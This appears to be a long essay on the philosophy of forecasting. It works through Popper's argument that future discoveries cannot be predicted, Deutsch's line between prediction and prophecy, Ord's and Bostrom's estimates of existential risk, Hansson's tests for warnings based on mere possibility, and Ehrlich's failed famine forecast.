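### Why nobody can predict a discovery in full

Popper called the second premise the decisive step. His simplest argument for it is that if human knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blogger naimisha_forest gives the internet as an example in *Can we predict the future course of history?* If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would already have been part of what people knew in 1957.

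The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made the same point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that he has just invented it himself. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because making the prediction means working out the concept.

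The story is convincing partly because a wheel is so simple that a good description is almost enough to make one. Most inventions need much more than a description. People imagined flying machines for centuries before anyone could build one that worked, and they could predict that humans would one day fly without knowing how to design an aeroplane. MacIntyre's argument therefore applies to predicting the new idea that makes an invention possible, but not always to predicting what the invention will do.

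Popper accepted that his simple argument was not a logical proof. He published a proof in 1950, but became dissatisfied with it and wrote a fuller version, which appeared in *The Open Universe* in 1982. He aimed to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, because it can complete the prediction only after the event.

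As a simplified example, suppose someone asks a computer to predict the result of a calculation that takes it ten hours. If it works through the same steps at the same speed, it will have its prediction no sooner than the result. If it finds a shortcut that takes six hours, it will simply have reached the result four hours early.

No predictor, however fast, can correctly answer every question about its own behaviour, either. For example, if the computer must print "yes" or "no" in reply to the question "Will the next word you print be 'no'?", its answer will be wrong whichever word it prints.

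However, neither example rules out the computer predicting something about its results. Before it multiplies 4,371 by 9, it can predict that the answer will be divisible by 9. These examples are much simpler than Popper's proof, but they show the difference between predicting a result in full and predicting something about it. Many objections to his argument depend on that difference.

Popper applied his proof to groups as well as individuals. Even if several predictors study one another, the group can't work out its own future results in advance. He concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. He admitted that people might accept the logic and still suspect that such a formal argument had no real importance.

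McDonough traces the second premise to Popper's belief that the world is more like a cloud, which changes shape unpredictably, than a clock, which runs in an orderly way. This is weaker support, because it makes the premise depend on how disorderly the world is. The computer in the example runs in an orderly way, and it still can't predict its own results before it produces them.

### Predictions that Popper allows

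Popper thought the future was partly knowable. In his 1948 lecture "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", he argued that scientists mostly make conditional predictions. In one of his examples, a physicist can say under what conditions a boiler will explode. An economist can similarly say that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal trading.

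A scientist can turn a conditional prediction into an unconditional one by establishing that the conditions hold. For example, a doctor who knows the effects of scarlet fever and finds that a patient has it can predict a rash. The boiler inspectors at Brockton could not do this, because no test could find the crack.

Long-range predictions need conditions that stay the same. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system repeats its movements and is too far from other stars for them to disturb it much. Popper argued that societies, by contrast, keep changing, and that new discoveries create situations that have never occurred before. He therefore thought that our ability to predict eclipses was no reason to expect that we could predict revolutions.

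Popper accepted that history repeats itself in some ways. He said a historian who studied how earlier tyrannies arose might foresee a new one to a limited degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, describing every historical event as unique and unconditional scientific predictions about history as therefore impossible in principle. Popper's weaker claim is easier to defend, because if events had nothing in common, economists could not make conditional predictions about black markets either.

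In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper also described technological predictions, which are predictions about what people must do to achieve or avoid a result. For example, an engineer might predict that a shelter will survive a typhoon only if it has concrete buttresses on its north side. This prediction is useful even if nobody knows when the next typhoon will come. Popper contrasted it with a weather forecast that a typhoon is coming, which he called a prophecy. Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* describes the contrast as "if you want A, do B" versus "A will happen". Popper was using "prophecy" more broadly here than in his argument about discoveries, because a weather forecast does not depend on future knowledge.

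Popper observed that scientists can also state natural laws as limits on what anyone can do. For example, the second law of thermodynamics implies that nobody can build a 100 per cent efficient machine. Such limits are useful for thinking about new hazards because they apply to machines that nobody has designed yet. He thought that social scientists could find similar limits, but his examples were less certain. He described the claim that a government can't pursue full employment without inflation as promising but still open.

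### Piecemeal engineering

Since nobody can foresee all the effects of a policy, Popper wanted governments to make changes in a way that would expose their mistakes. In what he called piecemeal engineering, reformers aim at one specific goal at a time, watch for unintended effects and adjust the policy when they find them. The alternative, which he called Utopian engineering, is to rebuild a whole society according to a plan.

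Suppose a city council lowers the speed limit on a few streets, expecting fewer injuries. If injuries do not fall, or if drivers switch to side streets and hit people there, the council can restore the old limit. But suppose it also redesigns the junctions, moves the bus stops and makes seven other changes in the same month. If injuries then rise, any of 1,023 combinations of the ten changes could be responsible, so the council will not know what to change.

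Popper also argued on political grounds that a government that has reorganised millions of lives has a strong motive to silence people who say the plan isn't working, and without their criticism it can't find its mistakes. He thought piecemeal engineering could include changes as large as rewriting a constitution, provided the reformers expected to make mistakes and looked for them.

Trial and error works well when harm appears soon and people can undo it. The damage from CFCs met neither condition, and the method is even weaker against something that copies itself and can't be recalled, such as a mirror bacterium. The same exceptions apply to Aaron Wildavsky's later defence of trial and error.

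### What people can still know about future discoveries

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an article from an American institute for free-market economics, argues that Popper made the second premise true by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later and don't have now, nobody has it now. The article compares this to a professor telling a class that they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know, which is true but doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

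This is a good objection to Popper's claim that he had refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons", but it weakens his conclusion much less. Popper's wording begins with an "if", and the evidence that knowledge grows in unexpected ways comes from history. Mises Wire accepts that evidence and thinks it likely that unknown discoveries will influence the future. So Popper's conclusion rests partly on a long record of surprises, which is strong evidence but not proof.

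McDonough correctly points out that Popper's first premise refers to human knowledge in general, while the second covers only scientific knowledge. He argues that Popper's reasoning therefore refutes Marx, who claimed to have a science of history, but not Oswald Spengler, a German writer who relied on intuition to forecast the decline of Western civilisation. This gap is not a reason to trust Spengler's intuition. It also matters little for technological hazards, because inventions depend heavily on scientific and technical knowledge.

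A more practical objection is that people can predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing how. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a set. Popper's argument does not rule this out, because they knew what television would do but not which discoveries would make it possible. Such a forecast still needs other evidence, since Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, distinguishes a prediction from a lucky guess that comes true without any.

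Even an expert with good evidence can be wrong about when a problem will be solved. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within twenty years. He had good reason to think fusion could supply energy, since it powered the sun and hydrogen bombs. But the date depended on how hard the remaining problems were, and physicists could find that out only by working on them. Twenty years later they still had no way to get useful energy from controlled fusion.

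Popper's argument concerns what a society can know about its own future discoveries, so an outsider may still be able to predict what a group will discover. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by scientists on the American atomic bomb project, predicted that Soviet scientists could repeat the project's work within a few years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The Americans could make this forecast because they already knew that a bomb was possible and roughly what building one required. When people already understand a dangerous technology in one place, its spread is much easier to predict than its first invention. Humanity as a whole has no outsider who could predict its discoveries in this way.

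It may also be possible to forecast how fast a technology will improve without knowing what the improvements will be. Understanding Society (2009), a blog on the philosophy of social science, lists extrapolating current trends among the basic ways to predict social events. For example, the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. Engineers could use that trend to plan, although they didn't know how their successors would make each new generation.

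Popper replies that trends are not laws because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they depend on conditions and can stop or reverse when those conditions change. For example, processor clock speeds rose steeply for years, then stalled in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat. A small change in a trend's rate can also have a large effect over time. Something that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, but only about tenfold if it doubles every three years.

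In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured how reliable such trends have been, using cost records for 53 technologies. For various past dates, they forecast later costs from the earlier ones and compared the forecasts with what happened. The errors grew predictably with the length of the forecast, so a forecaster could estimate how wrong she was likely to be. This is good evidence that people can predict something about the growth of knowledge. However, it concerns the costs of technologies that already existed, and falling costs don't show what new kinds of things people will invent or what harm those might do.

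Forecasters now score predictions of progress in artificial intelligence too. Somebody who can't say what will happen may still be able to give a probability. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If a company has 20 such drugs and their chances are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. The company can know this without knowing which drug it will be. The estimate relies on a record of many past drug trials, which is the kind of repetition that Popper required for long-range prediction. There is no such record for a discovery unlike any earlier one.

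Short-term forecasts are safer partly because there is less time for new knowledge to affect the outcome. In January 2009 Understanding Society listed several social events that people could predict, at least as probabilities. Two were that, within six months, unemployment in Michigan would pass 10 per cent and the governor of Illinois would leave office. Both came true. A third forecast, that Germany would lead the world in solar energy research by 2020, was riskier because it depended on eleven years of discoveries in Germany and elsewhere.

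Popper's argument therefore shows that some events are unpredictable, but not which ones. Mises Wire points out that even if nobody can predict everything important in history, somebody might still know that capitalism is doomed. To dismiss a forecast, a critic needs a reason, specific to the case, to think that new knowledge would change the result. It isn't enough to reply, as a follower of Popper could, that a discovery might change almost anything, including the fate of capitalism.

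### A machine that nobody has invented

The same applies to warnings about technology. Suppose two people write to a government about home heating. The first writes that within thirty years somebody will invent a refrigerator-sized box that can store a whole winter's heat, and that every house will have one. The second writes that if anybody builds such a box, it will contain a dangerous amount of energy.

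The first writer's prediction depends on a discovery that nobody has made. She may turn out to be right, but she can't derive the invention or its date from anything people know now. The second writer can support her claim with arithmetic. If a house needs 10,000 kilowatt-hours of heat for the winter, a box that supplies it must hold at least that much energy, however it works, which is about as much as 8.6 tonnes of TNT releases.

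The danger also depends on how quickly the energy could escape, which depends on how the box works. About two and a half tonnes of dry firewood hold as much energy as the box, and people keep woodpiles next to their houses. The second writer can therefore predict how much energy an accident could release, but she would need a fuller description of the box to predict what the accident would be like, including whether the box would explode.

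Her warning is still useful. The government could ban the sale of any heat store of this size until a test has shown how fast it can release its energy. The ban would cost almost nothing if the box were never invented. Building special fire stations now would be harder to justify, because their value would depend on the chance that somebody invents the box, which neither writer has a good way to estimate.

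Warnings often combine conditional predictions with predictions about future knowledge. When Adamala and her colleagues wrote that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, they made a conditional prediction about an organism they could describe. Their estimate that nobody could make such bacteria for at least a decade deserves less confidence, because it depended on how quickly scientists would solve open problems.

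## When a warning becomes a prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, turned Popper's argument about future discoveries into a test for forecasts in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In his terms, a prediction follows from a good explanation, whereas a prophecy depends on knowledge that nobody has yet created. Experts can prophesy too, and some of Deutsch's best examples are experts who relied on the best knowledge of their day.

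### Predictions need good explanations

Deutsch considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for what it explains. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, he gave an example from Jules Verne's novel *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written around 1870, when nobody knew whether the South Pole lay on land or on frozen sea. Verne reasoned that icebergs come from glaciers, that glaciers form on land, and that the far south has many more icebergs than the far north. He correctly concluded that there must be a continent in the south. Replacing the land with frozen sea would leave the icebergs unexplained.

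The theory that flu epidemics come every eleven years, which helped persuade American officials in 1976, was much easier to vary. Nobody had explained the interval, so the theory's supporters could have changed eleven to thirteen without changing anything else they believed.

When Walker asked how to judge whether an explanation is hard to vary, Deutsch answered that critics must have refuted its rivals and the assumptions behind them. Someone could claim that the Earth is flat and only looks round because light bends, but would have to replace many other explanations that work well. This standard depends on somebody having thought of the rivals, so it is less reassuring for a new hazard that only a few people have studied. For example, the designers of Castle Bravo had a theory that nobody had refuted, but it left out a nuclear reaction.

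Deutsch's best-known example of prophecy is a speech that the physicist Albert Michelson gave in 1894 at the opening of a laboratory in Chicago. Michelson said that physicists had already discovered the most important fundamental laws, and that the chance of anyone ever replacing them was "exceedingly remote". Within about a decade, physicists had discovered radioactivity and begun to develop relativity and quantum theory. Deutsch points out that Michelson had judged the odds using the physics of 1894, from which he couldn't have predicted what would replace it. He had never thought of relativity, so he had not judged how likely it was.

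Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Popper. Noah, a blogger, quotes him in *The Unknowable Future* as saying that no good explanation can predict an outcome, or its probability, when new knowledge will affect it. Michelson's mistake doesn't prove this stronger claim. Physicists had overturned or extended their basic theories before, so in 1894 a more cautious speaker could have said that another upheaval was fairly likely, without knowing what it would be.

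Deutsch also asks what an expert in 1900 could have forecast about energy. Nobody knew that radioactivity could produce power, so she would have left out nuclear energy. If someone had told her that nuclear power would arrive by the middle of the century, she might have forecast that people would burn much less coal and oil, and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. She would still have been wrong, because the result also depended on how people responded to nuclear power, and she could not have known that an environmental movement would turn them against it.

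A conditional prediction from the same period has held up much better. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius, somewhat more than most climate scientists now expect. At the rate people were then burning coal, the change would have taken many centuries. Arrhenius could use physics to estimate how much warming the gas would cause, but not how fast people would produce it.

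Even the orbit of Mars is predictable only if nobody moves the planet. Deutsch told Walker that people might one day know how to move it and want to, but that this would take an extreme change in the human condition, whereas people are already changing the atmosphere. He admits that nobody can be sure which parts of the future new knowledge will affect. Judgments about whether a forecast is a prophecy therefore also depend on current explanations, and can be mistaken.

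In *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* (2021), Ćirković and the philosopher Mark Walker argue that the universe will probably become less predictable as more of it comes under deliberate control. But control can also make things more predictable. The temperature of a room with a thermostat is easier to forecast than the weather outside, because we know what temperature the owner wants and that she can get it.

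Deutsch uses asteroids as an example of a danger with a known probability. Astronomers understand how rocks in the asteroid belt move, so they can calculate the chance that one will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. Deutsch says nobody can estimate the chance for objects from elsewhere, such as another galaxy or the Oort cloud, a distant shell of icy bodies around the solar system. He overstates the difference, because astronomers regularly see comets from the Oort cloud and can count them. Craters on the Moon, which come from objects of every origin, also limit how often large ones can have arrived. These estimates are rougher than those calculated from orbits, but they are still based on evidence.

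In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its path, so even the better figure for how often asteroids will hit the Earth now holds only if nobody deflects them.

### Does prophecy lean towards pessimism?

Deutsch argues that people who try to foresee unknowable things tend to be too pessimistic, because they can see today's problems but not the solutions that others will find. *The Beginning of Infinity*, Berry's (2011) review of Deutsch's book, retells one of Deutsch's examples. In the 1970s a friend of his worried about colour television because the red in its screens came from europium, a rare element. The friend thought society would split into people who could afford a colour set and people who couldn't. Engineers later developed other displays, including liquid crystal ones.

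The example fits Deutsch's argument, but imperfectly. Many early liquid-crystal screens had backlights that also used europium. One reason the feared division never appeared is that mines supplied enough europium without any new invention.

Forecasts can also be too optimistic, as when Homi Bhabha expected controlled fusion energy within twenty years. Deutsch told Walker that people speculating in the nineteenth century overestimated progress more often than they underestimated it. He blames the later pessimism on a change in the intellectual climate. But if ignorance of future solutions always made forecasters pessimistic, it should have done so in the nineteenth century too. The bias must depend partly on what people at the time expect from technology.

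A forecaster who knew about such a bias could also correct for it. If she finds that only a third of the shortages she once thought certain have happened, she can put the chance of the next one at about 33 per cent, even without knowing what solution might prevent it. This only works if the next shortage resembles the earlier ones.

New knowledge also creates hazards, which forecasters will miss for the same reason they miss solutions. In 1925, someone forecasting the dangers of refrigerators might have expected deaths from their poisonous gases to rise with sales. Because she would not have foreseen CFCs, which largely solved that problem, she would have overestimated the deaths and missed the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer.

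A solution can also come too late. In *The Bright Side*, an extract from his book, Deutsch writes that attempts at improvement fail "always because we did not know enough, in time". Suppose a hazard has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and researchers have a 4 per cent chance each year of finding a complete solution. The chance that the disaster comes first is about one in three. Ignoring the research would make disaster seem certain eventually, but trusting that a solution exists could lead people to wrongly stop worrying.

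Deutsch told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that he defines optimism as the view that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that people can obtain this knowledge. He doesn't claim that people will always find a solution in time. Asked what worried him most, he named weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies.

Deutsch applies the same rule to hopeful forecasts. Walker reminded him of a passage in his book about humans becoming immortal within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had said people would solve the problem by a certain time, he had been prophesying and was wrong. He could defend only the claim that no known law sets a fixed limit on the human lifespan.

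### The dispute over one in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. According to Walker's summary, Ord adds up the separate risks, allows for how people will respond to them, and claims only that the total is of the right order of magnitude. Asked whether such estimates should help people set priorities, Deutsch said "absolutely not", except where the probabilities come from good explanations.

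Ord's figure for asteroids and comets, about one in a million for the century, comes closest to meeting that condition. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in 30, but that risk depends on what biologists will invent, who will misuse it and what defences others will develop. His largest figure, one in ten, is for artificial intelligence. Nearly all of his one in six total therefore comes from technologies whose future nobody can calculate the way astronomers calculate an orbit.

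Deutsch also objects more generally to the view that people gain knowledge by raising their credence, or degree of belief expressed as a probability, in true theories. He does not dispute Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. *The Worldview of David Deutsch* quotes his argument that the denial of an explanation is not itself an explanation. "The sun is powered by nuclear fusion" explains why the sun shines, but its denial explains nothing. A scientist who gave the fusion theory a credence of 30 per cent would have to give its denial 70 per cent, even though the denial would be of no use to her as a theory.

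This is a good reason not to judge a theory by its credence, but it doesn't refute Ord. Neither "A catastrophe will happen this century" nor its denial is an explanation. People can be more or less confident that an event will happen even if probability is a poor way to compare theories.

The statistician Leonard Savage raised a more relevant objection. He distinguished small worlds, in which people can consider every possibility before acting, from large worlds, in which they must deal with some possibilities as they arise. A card game is a small world because everyone knows what is in the pack, while the next century is a large one. Walker reports that Savage thought Bayesian methods were a sensible way to make decisions only in small worlds.

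The case for stating credences anyway is mainly practical. Governments have to divide limited money among risks. An official who rejects a precaution to save money is acting as if the risk were below the precaution's break-even probability, whether or not she names a figure. If she states her estimate, others can challenge it.

People can also check a forecaster's probabilities when there are many of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run tournaments in which volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, mostly ones that would be settled within about a year. The best forecasters did much better than chance, even though the events depended on what people would learn and decide. This counts against Deutsch's claim that new knowledge makes it impossible even to give a probability. Deutsch told Walker that he didn't know Tetlock's research.

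Nobody can check a single estimate for a whole century in this way. If humanity survives to 2120, that will be consistent with a risk of one in six and with a risk of one in 6,000. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who studies decisions about technology, points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that even an exact figure from an expert leaves people uncertain unless they are fully convinced that the expert is right.

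Stating risks as numbers does at least expose disagreements that words would hide. According to Bostrom (2009), the philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity would fail to survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, relying partly on the doomsday argument, a disputed way of estimating humanity's future from the number of people born so far. If the risk is the same in every century, this is about 7 per cent a century. Ord's one in six, repeated for five centuries, would give about 60 per cent. Ord's definition of the disaster is slightly different, since it includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Even so, both philosophers might call the risk "serious" while their estimates per century differ by a factor of more than two.

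One in six is therefore best treated as a summary of Ord's judgement rather than a measured rate. If he is right about the order of magnitude, the true figure could be anywhere from about one in 20 to one in two. His estimate is precise enough for deciding on a precaution that would be worthwhile even at one in 1,000, but not for a decision that depends on whether the figure is one in six or one in 60.

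### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't uninvent things. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

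Bostrom's main example begins with the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. Later research showed that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban would probably have failed, and a few people would have destroyed cities for money, for revenge or out of curiosity.

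Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A general defence would require constant surveillance of everyone, which he admits has serious drawbacks.

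Deutsch told Walker that this defence is "a recipe for totalitarianism" and that the urn's arithmetic is wrong. Suppose each draw has a 1 per cent chance of being black. The chance of 100 safe draws in a row is then 37 per cent, and the chance of 1,000 is close to zero. Deutsch replies that every white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge makes people more resilient. If the chance started at 1 per cent and fell by a fiftieth after each safe draw, the chance of never drawing a black ball would be about 61 per cent. But if discoveries created dangers faster than they removed them, the risk would rise with every draw.

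Deutsch uses history to defend the hopeful version. Every other human species is extinct, and almost every earlier civilisation has been destroyed. He argues that a little more knowledge, about hygiene or irrigation for instance, would have saved them, and that no civilisation has died from creating too much scientific knowledge. Bostrom agrees that no civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, but notes that European inventions were disastrous for the peoples of the Americas and Australia. History also can't show us what happens once a few people can do worldwide damage, because no earlier civilisation had that power.

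Part of Deutsch's criticism applies only to the simplest version of the urn. Bostrom writes that a danger can end when somebody develops a defence, and he suggests imagining strings between some of the balls. He rejects stopping all technological development, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe. He wants people to delay dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones, so that the defence comes first if possible. Deutsch also wants more work on defences, including against artificial pandemics. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can recognise and slow dangerous research without also slowing protective research.

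*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* supports Deutsch's view with a model in which every black ball has a white one as its antidote. In this model, drawing several balls at once is safer than drawing them one at a time, because a danger and its antidote may arrive together. Faster progress also shortens the wait for the antidote when the danger comes first. Suppose a new weapon has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in each year without a defence. The overall chance of disaster is 33 per cent if the defence takes 20 years and 18 per cent if it takes 10.

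These results depend on every danger having an antidote, and on people surviving long enough to find it. Speeding up science may also do little for the other work that safety requires. ASME's national boiler code came about nine years after the Brockton explosion, although engineers already knew how to build a safer joint. The essay argues that a ban on dangerous research might also block work on antidotes. For example, restrictions on biological research could delay vaccines as well as weapons.

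By Deutsch's own standard, nobody can know what proportion of future inventions will be black balls. Nor can anyone know that white balls will remove them fast enough, because that also depends on future inventions. His argument shows that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow from the urn alone, but it can't establish that the urn is safe.

### Mere possibilities

Many people who warn about new technology say only that something could happen. Hansson calls this reasoning a mere possibility argument. In its negative form, *A* can lead to *B* and *B* would be bad, so nobody should do *A*. In its positive form, *A* can lead to *B* and *B* would be good, so people should do *A*.

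*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) gives a case where such an argument is good enough. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and prepares to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should obviously put it down. Even a tiny chance of a bullet is reason enough, because he would lose nothing by putting the pistol down and there is no comparable chance that pulling the trigger would save his life.

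Most decisions are less one-sided, because nearly any action could start a chain of events that ends in a war, and so could failing to take it. Since people can invent such possibilities without limit, Hansson warns against considering only those that somebody has mentioned, and against picking the ones that support a view one already holds. He proposes two tests.

His test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. He applies it to the warning that armies might use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. Governments might also use the robots to gather intelligence, which could make war less likely. The robots' effects on war are disputed, so Hansson doesn't claim that this possibility refutes the warning. But somebody who wants to ban the robots must explain why the bad effect is more plausible or more serious.

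A warning fails the test of alternative causes if the same harm is just as plausible without the technology. Critics of nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, warned that it would widen the gap between people who had it and people who didn't. Hansson answers that the same is true of almost any useful technology, including whatever would get the funding instead. The gap might be a good reason to share new technology more fairly, but not to single out nanotechnology.

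The warning about mirror bacteria passes both tests. Mirror bacteria would probably escape the immune systems of many species at once, and nobody has described another likely way for an organism to do that. People would also give up little by not making them.

The tests work best when people also have evidence. Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020) discusses the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella may cause autism. Scientists can't rule this out with certainty. But studies have found that autism is no more common among vaccinated children than others, and nobody has found a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it. It is just as possible that the vaccine protects against autism, and there is no reason to believe that either. The mere possibility that the vaccine causes autism is therefore no reason to refuse it.

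Some possibilities sound alarming even though little science supports them. In 1969 a writer warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert all the world's ordinary water and end life on Earth. As Hansson explains, its alleged properties were chemically implausible, and scientists soon showed by experiment that it didn't exist. It would have been hard to find an equal and opposite possibility to offset the warning, since nothing could match the benefit of avoiding the end of all life.

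A weakness of both tests is that they require people to compare how plausible two possibilities are, sometimes with hardly any evidence about either. Hansson partly addresses this problem by listing signs that an uncertain consequence deserves closer study. The consequence may involve something new, have no clear limit in space or time, or disturb a complex system that is in balance. CFCs had all three features before anyone had measured ozone loss.

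### Five questions to ask of a warning

The following five questions about warnings combine the arguments of Deutsch, Hansson and Popper with the earlier cases. Neither Deutsch nor Hansson offers a single checklist for warnings.

1. Does the warning state its conditions? "This will happen if people do that" is easier to check and to act on than "this will happen".
2. Does it rest on an explanation that is hard to vary? If someone could change the cause, the size or the date of the harm without having to change anything else, the explanation gives little support to those details.
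3. Does any part of it face a test now? Chemists could look for chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere long before they could measure a loss of ozone.
4. How far does the outcome depend on responses that nobody has yet invented? The more it does, the less anyone can infer from present knowledge about what will finally happen.
5. Does it claim a date or a probability that its grounds cannot support? A hazard can be real even if the date attached to it is a guess.

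These questions are useful for separating the parts of a warning, because a writer can put a sound conditional prediction and a prophecy in the same paragraph. They are not a scoring system, since people may reasonably act on a warning that does badly on several of them if the precaution is easy to take, as with the pistol.

### Ehrlich's famine forecast

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich observed that the world's population was doubling about every 35 years, and argued that food production could not keep up. He turned this warning into a prophecy by declaring that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone started. Walker keeps a collection of old forecasts, including this book, to remind himself not to prophesy.

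| Question | If population keeps outgrowing food, people will starve | Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Does it state its conditions? | Yes | No, because Ehrlich said no programme could prevent it |
| Is its explanation hard to vary? | Yes, because people need a minimum amount of food | No, because he could have moved the famines to the 1980s for the same reasons |
| Does it face a test now? | Yes, officials could compare harvests with population each year | Yes, for the same reason |
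| Does it depend on responses not yet invented? | No, because the condition allows for them | Yes, on future farming, birth control and government policy |
| Does it claim too exact a date or probability? | No | Yes, it gives a decade and a death toll as certain |

The conditional part of the warning is arithmetic. A population that doubles every 35 years grows about sevenfold in a century, so food production must grow as much to keep each person's share the same. Horgan quotes Deutsch as calling worries about overpopulation "fundamentally flawed", which is too sweeping if it includes this claim. Ehrlich also had reason to worry about India, which had suffered severe droughts in 1965 and 1966 and relied on large shipments of American wheat.

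The forecast was wrong. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people rather than hundreds of millions, and the global death rate fell. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, but its growth rate peaked around the time the book came out. Farmers used fertiliser, irrigation and new varieties of wheat and rice to grow much more food in each field.

Deutsch's account explains only part of this failure, because one of the most important solutions already existed in 1968. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed short, high-yielding wheat in Mexico, and India had imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. India's wheat harvest grew by more than 60 per cent between 1965 and 1970, from about 12 million tonnes to about 20 million, while its population grew by about 12 per cent. The 1968 harvest was already well above the previous record. Ehrlich could not have known how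 far the new seeds would spread, but he had good reason to doubt that famine was unavoidable.

India had bought the seed two years before Ehrlich's book appeared. His warning could therefore have helped to prevent the famine only by encouraging work that was already under way, and he had said that such work could not succeed in time. This gives him a weaker defence than Molina and Rowland, whose warning helped to protect the ozone layer.

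The two parts of Ehrlich's warning also supported different policies. The claim that famine would follow only if population outgrew food gave governments a reason to breed better crops and offer contraception, which would be useful even if the danger was smaller than he thought. Because he considered famine certain, he supported William and Paul Paddock's proposal to give food aid only to countries that it could save. The Paddocks had counted India among the countries beyond saving. If the United States had followed their advice during a bad harvest, many Indians could have starved because of the forecast.

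## What counts as an unknown unknown

An unknown unknown is a possibility that the people assessing a risk have not thought of. Paul Ehrlich's dismissal of new crops and famine relief was a different kind of mistake, because he knew about both.

The phrase "unknown unknowns" was common among engineers in American weapons procurement by the late 1960s, and contractors shortened it to "unk-unks". Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, made it famous on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. He distinguished known unknowns, the things people know they don't know, from "the ones we don't know we don't know". Iraq's weapons were a poor example of an unknown unknown, because everyone at the briefing had thought of them and the dispute was over whether the evidence supported the claim.

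One test is to ask an assessor, before anything has happened, to list what might go wrong. If she lists a possibility but can't say how likely it is, it is a known unknown. If she crosses it out as too unlikely, it is a dismissed risk. Only a possibility she never lists is an unknown unknown for her.

### Unknown to whom, and when?

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, sorts surprising disasters into three kinds. *Black Swans* (2017), a Norwegian Oil and Gas Association report to which he was a main contributor, explains the three kinds for the oil industry.

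- **Unknown to everyone.** No scientist anywhere has thought of the event. The report's example is a new type of virus.
- **Unknown to the assessors but known to others.** A man drinks from a container that usually holds water, and the liquid turns out to be poisonous. Other people knew this could happen, but he had not considered it.
- **Known but judged negligible.** The assessors thought of the event and then ignored it because they considered it so unlikely.

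Aven reserves the term "unknown unknown" for events that nobody has thought of. But an assessor who has never heard of a danger can't guard against it, even if someone in another country has published a paper on it. The danger is an unknown unknown to her, although the remedy is to ask more people rather than do new research.

A single mistake can involve more than one kind of surprise. Until about 1960, engineers believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments seemed to confirm this, but they used too little gas. A cloud of gas must reach a certain diameter before it can detonate, and later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode outdoors. The early experimenters were testing for an open-air explosion, but they had apparently not considered that the result might depend on the size of the cloud. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association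 reasonably says that events unknown to everyone are less likely in an industry with strong knowledge and long experience, but the gas experiments show that an industry can overestimate its knowledge.

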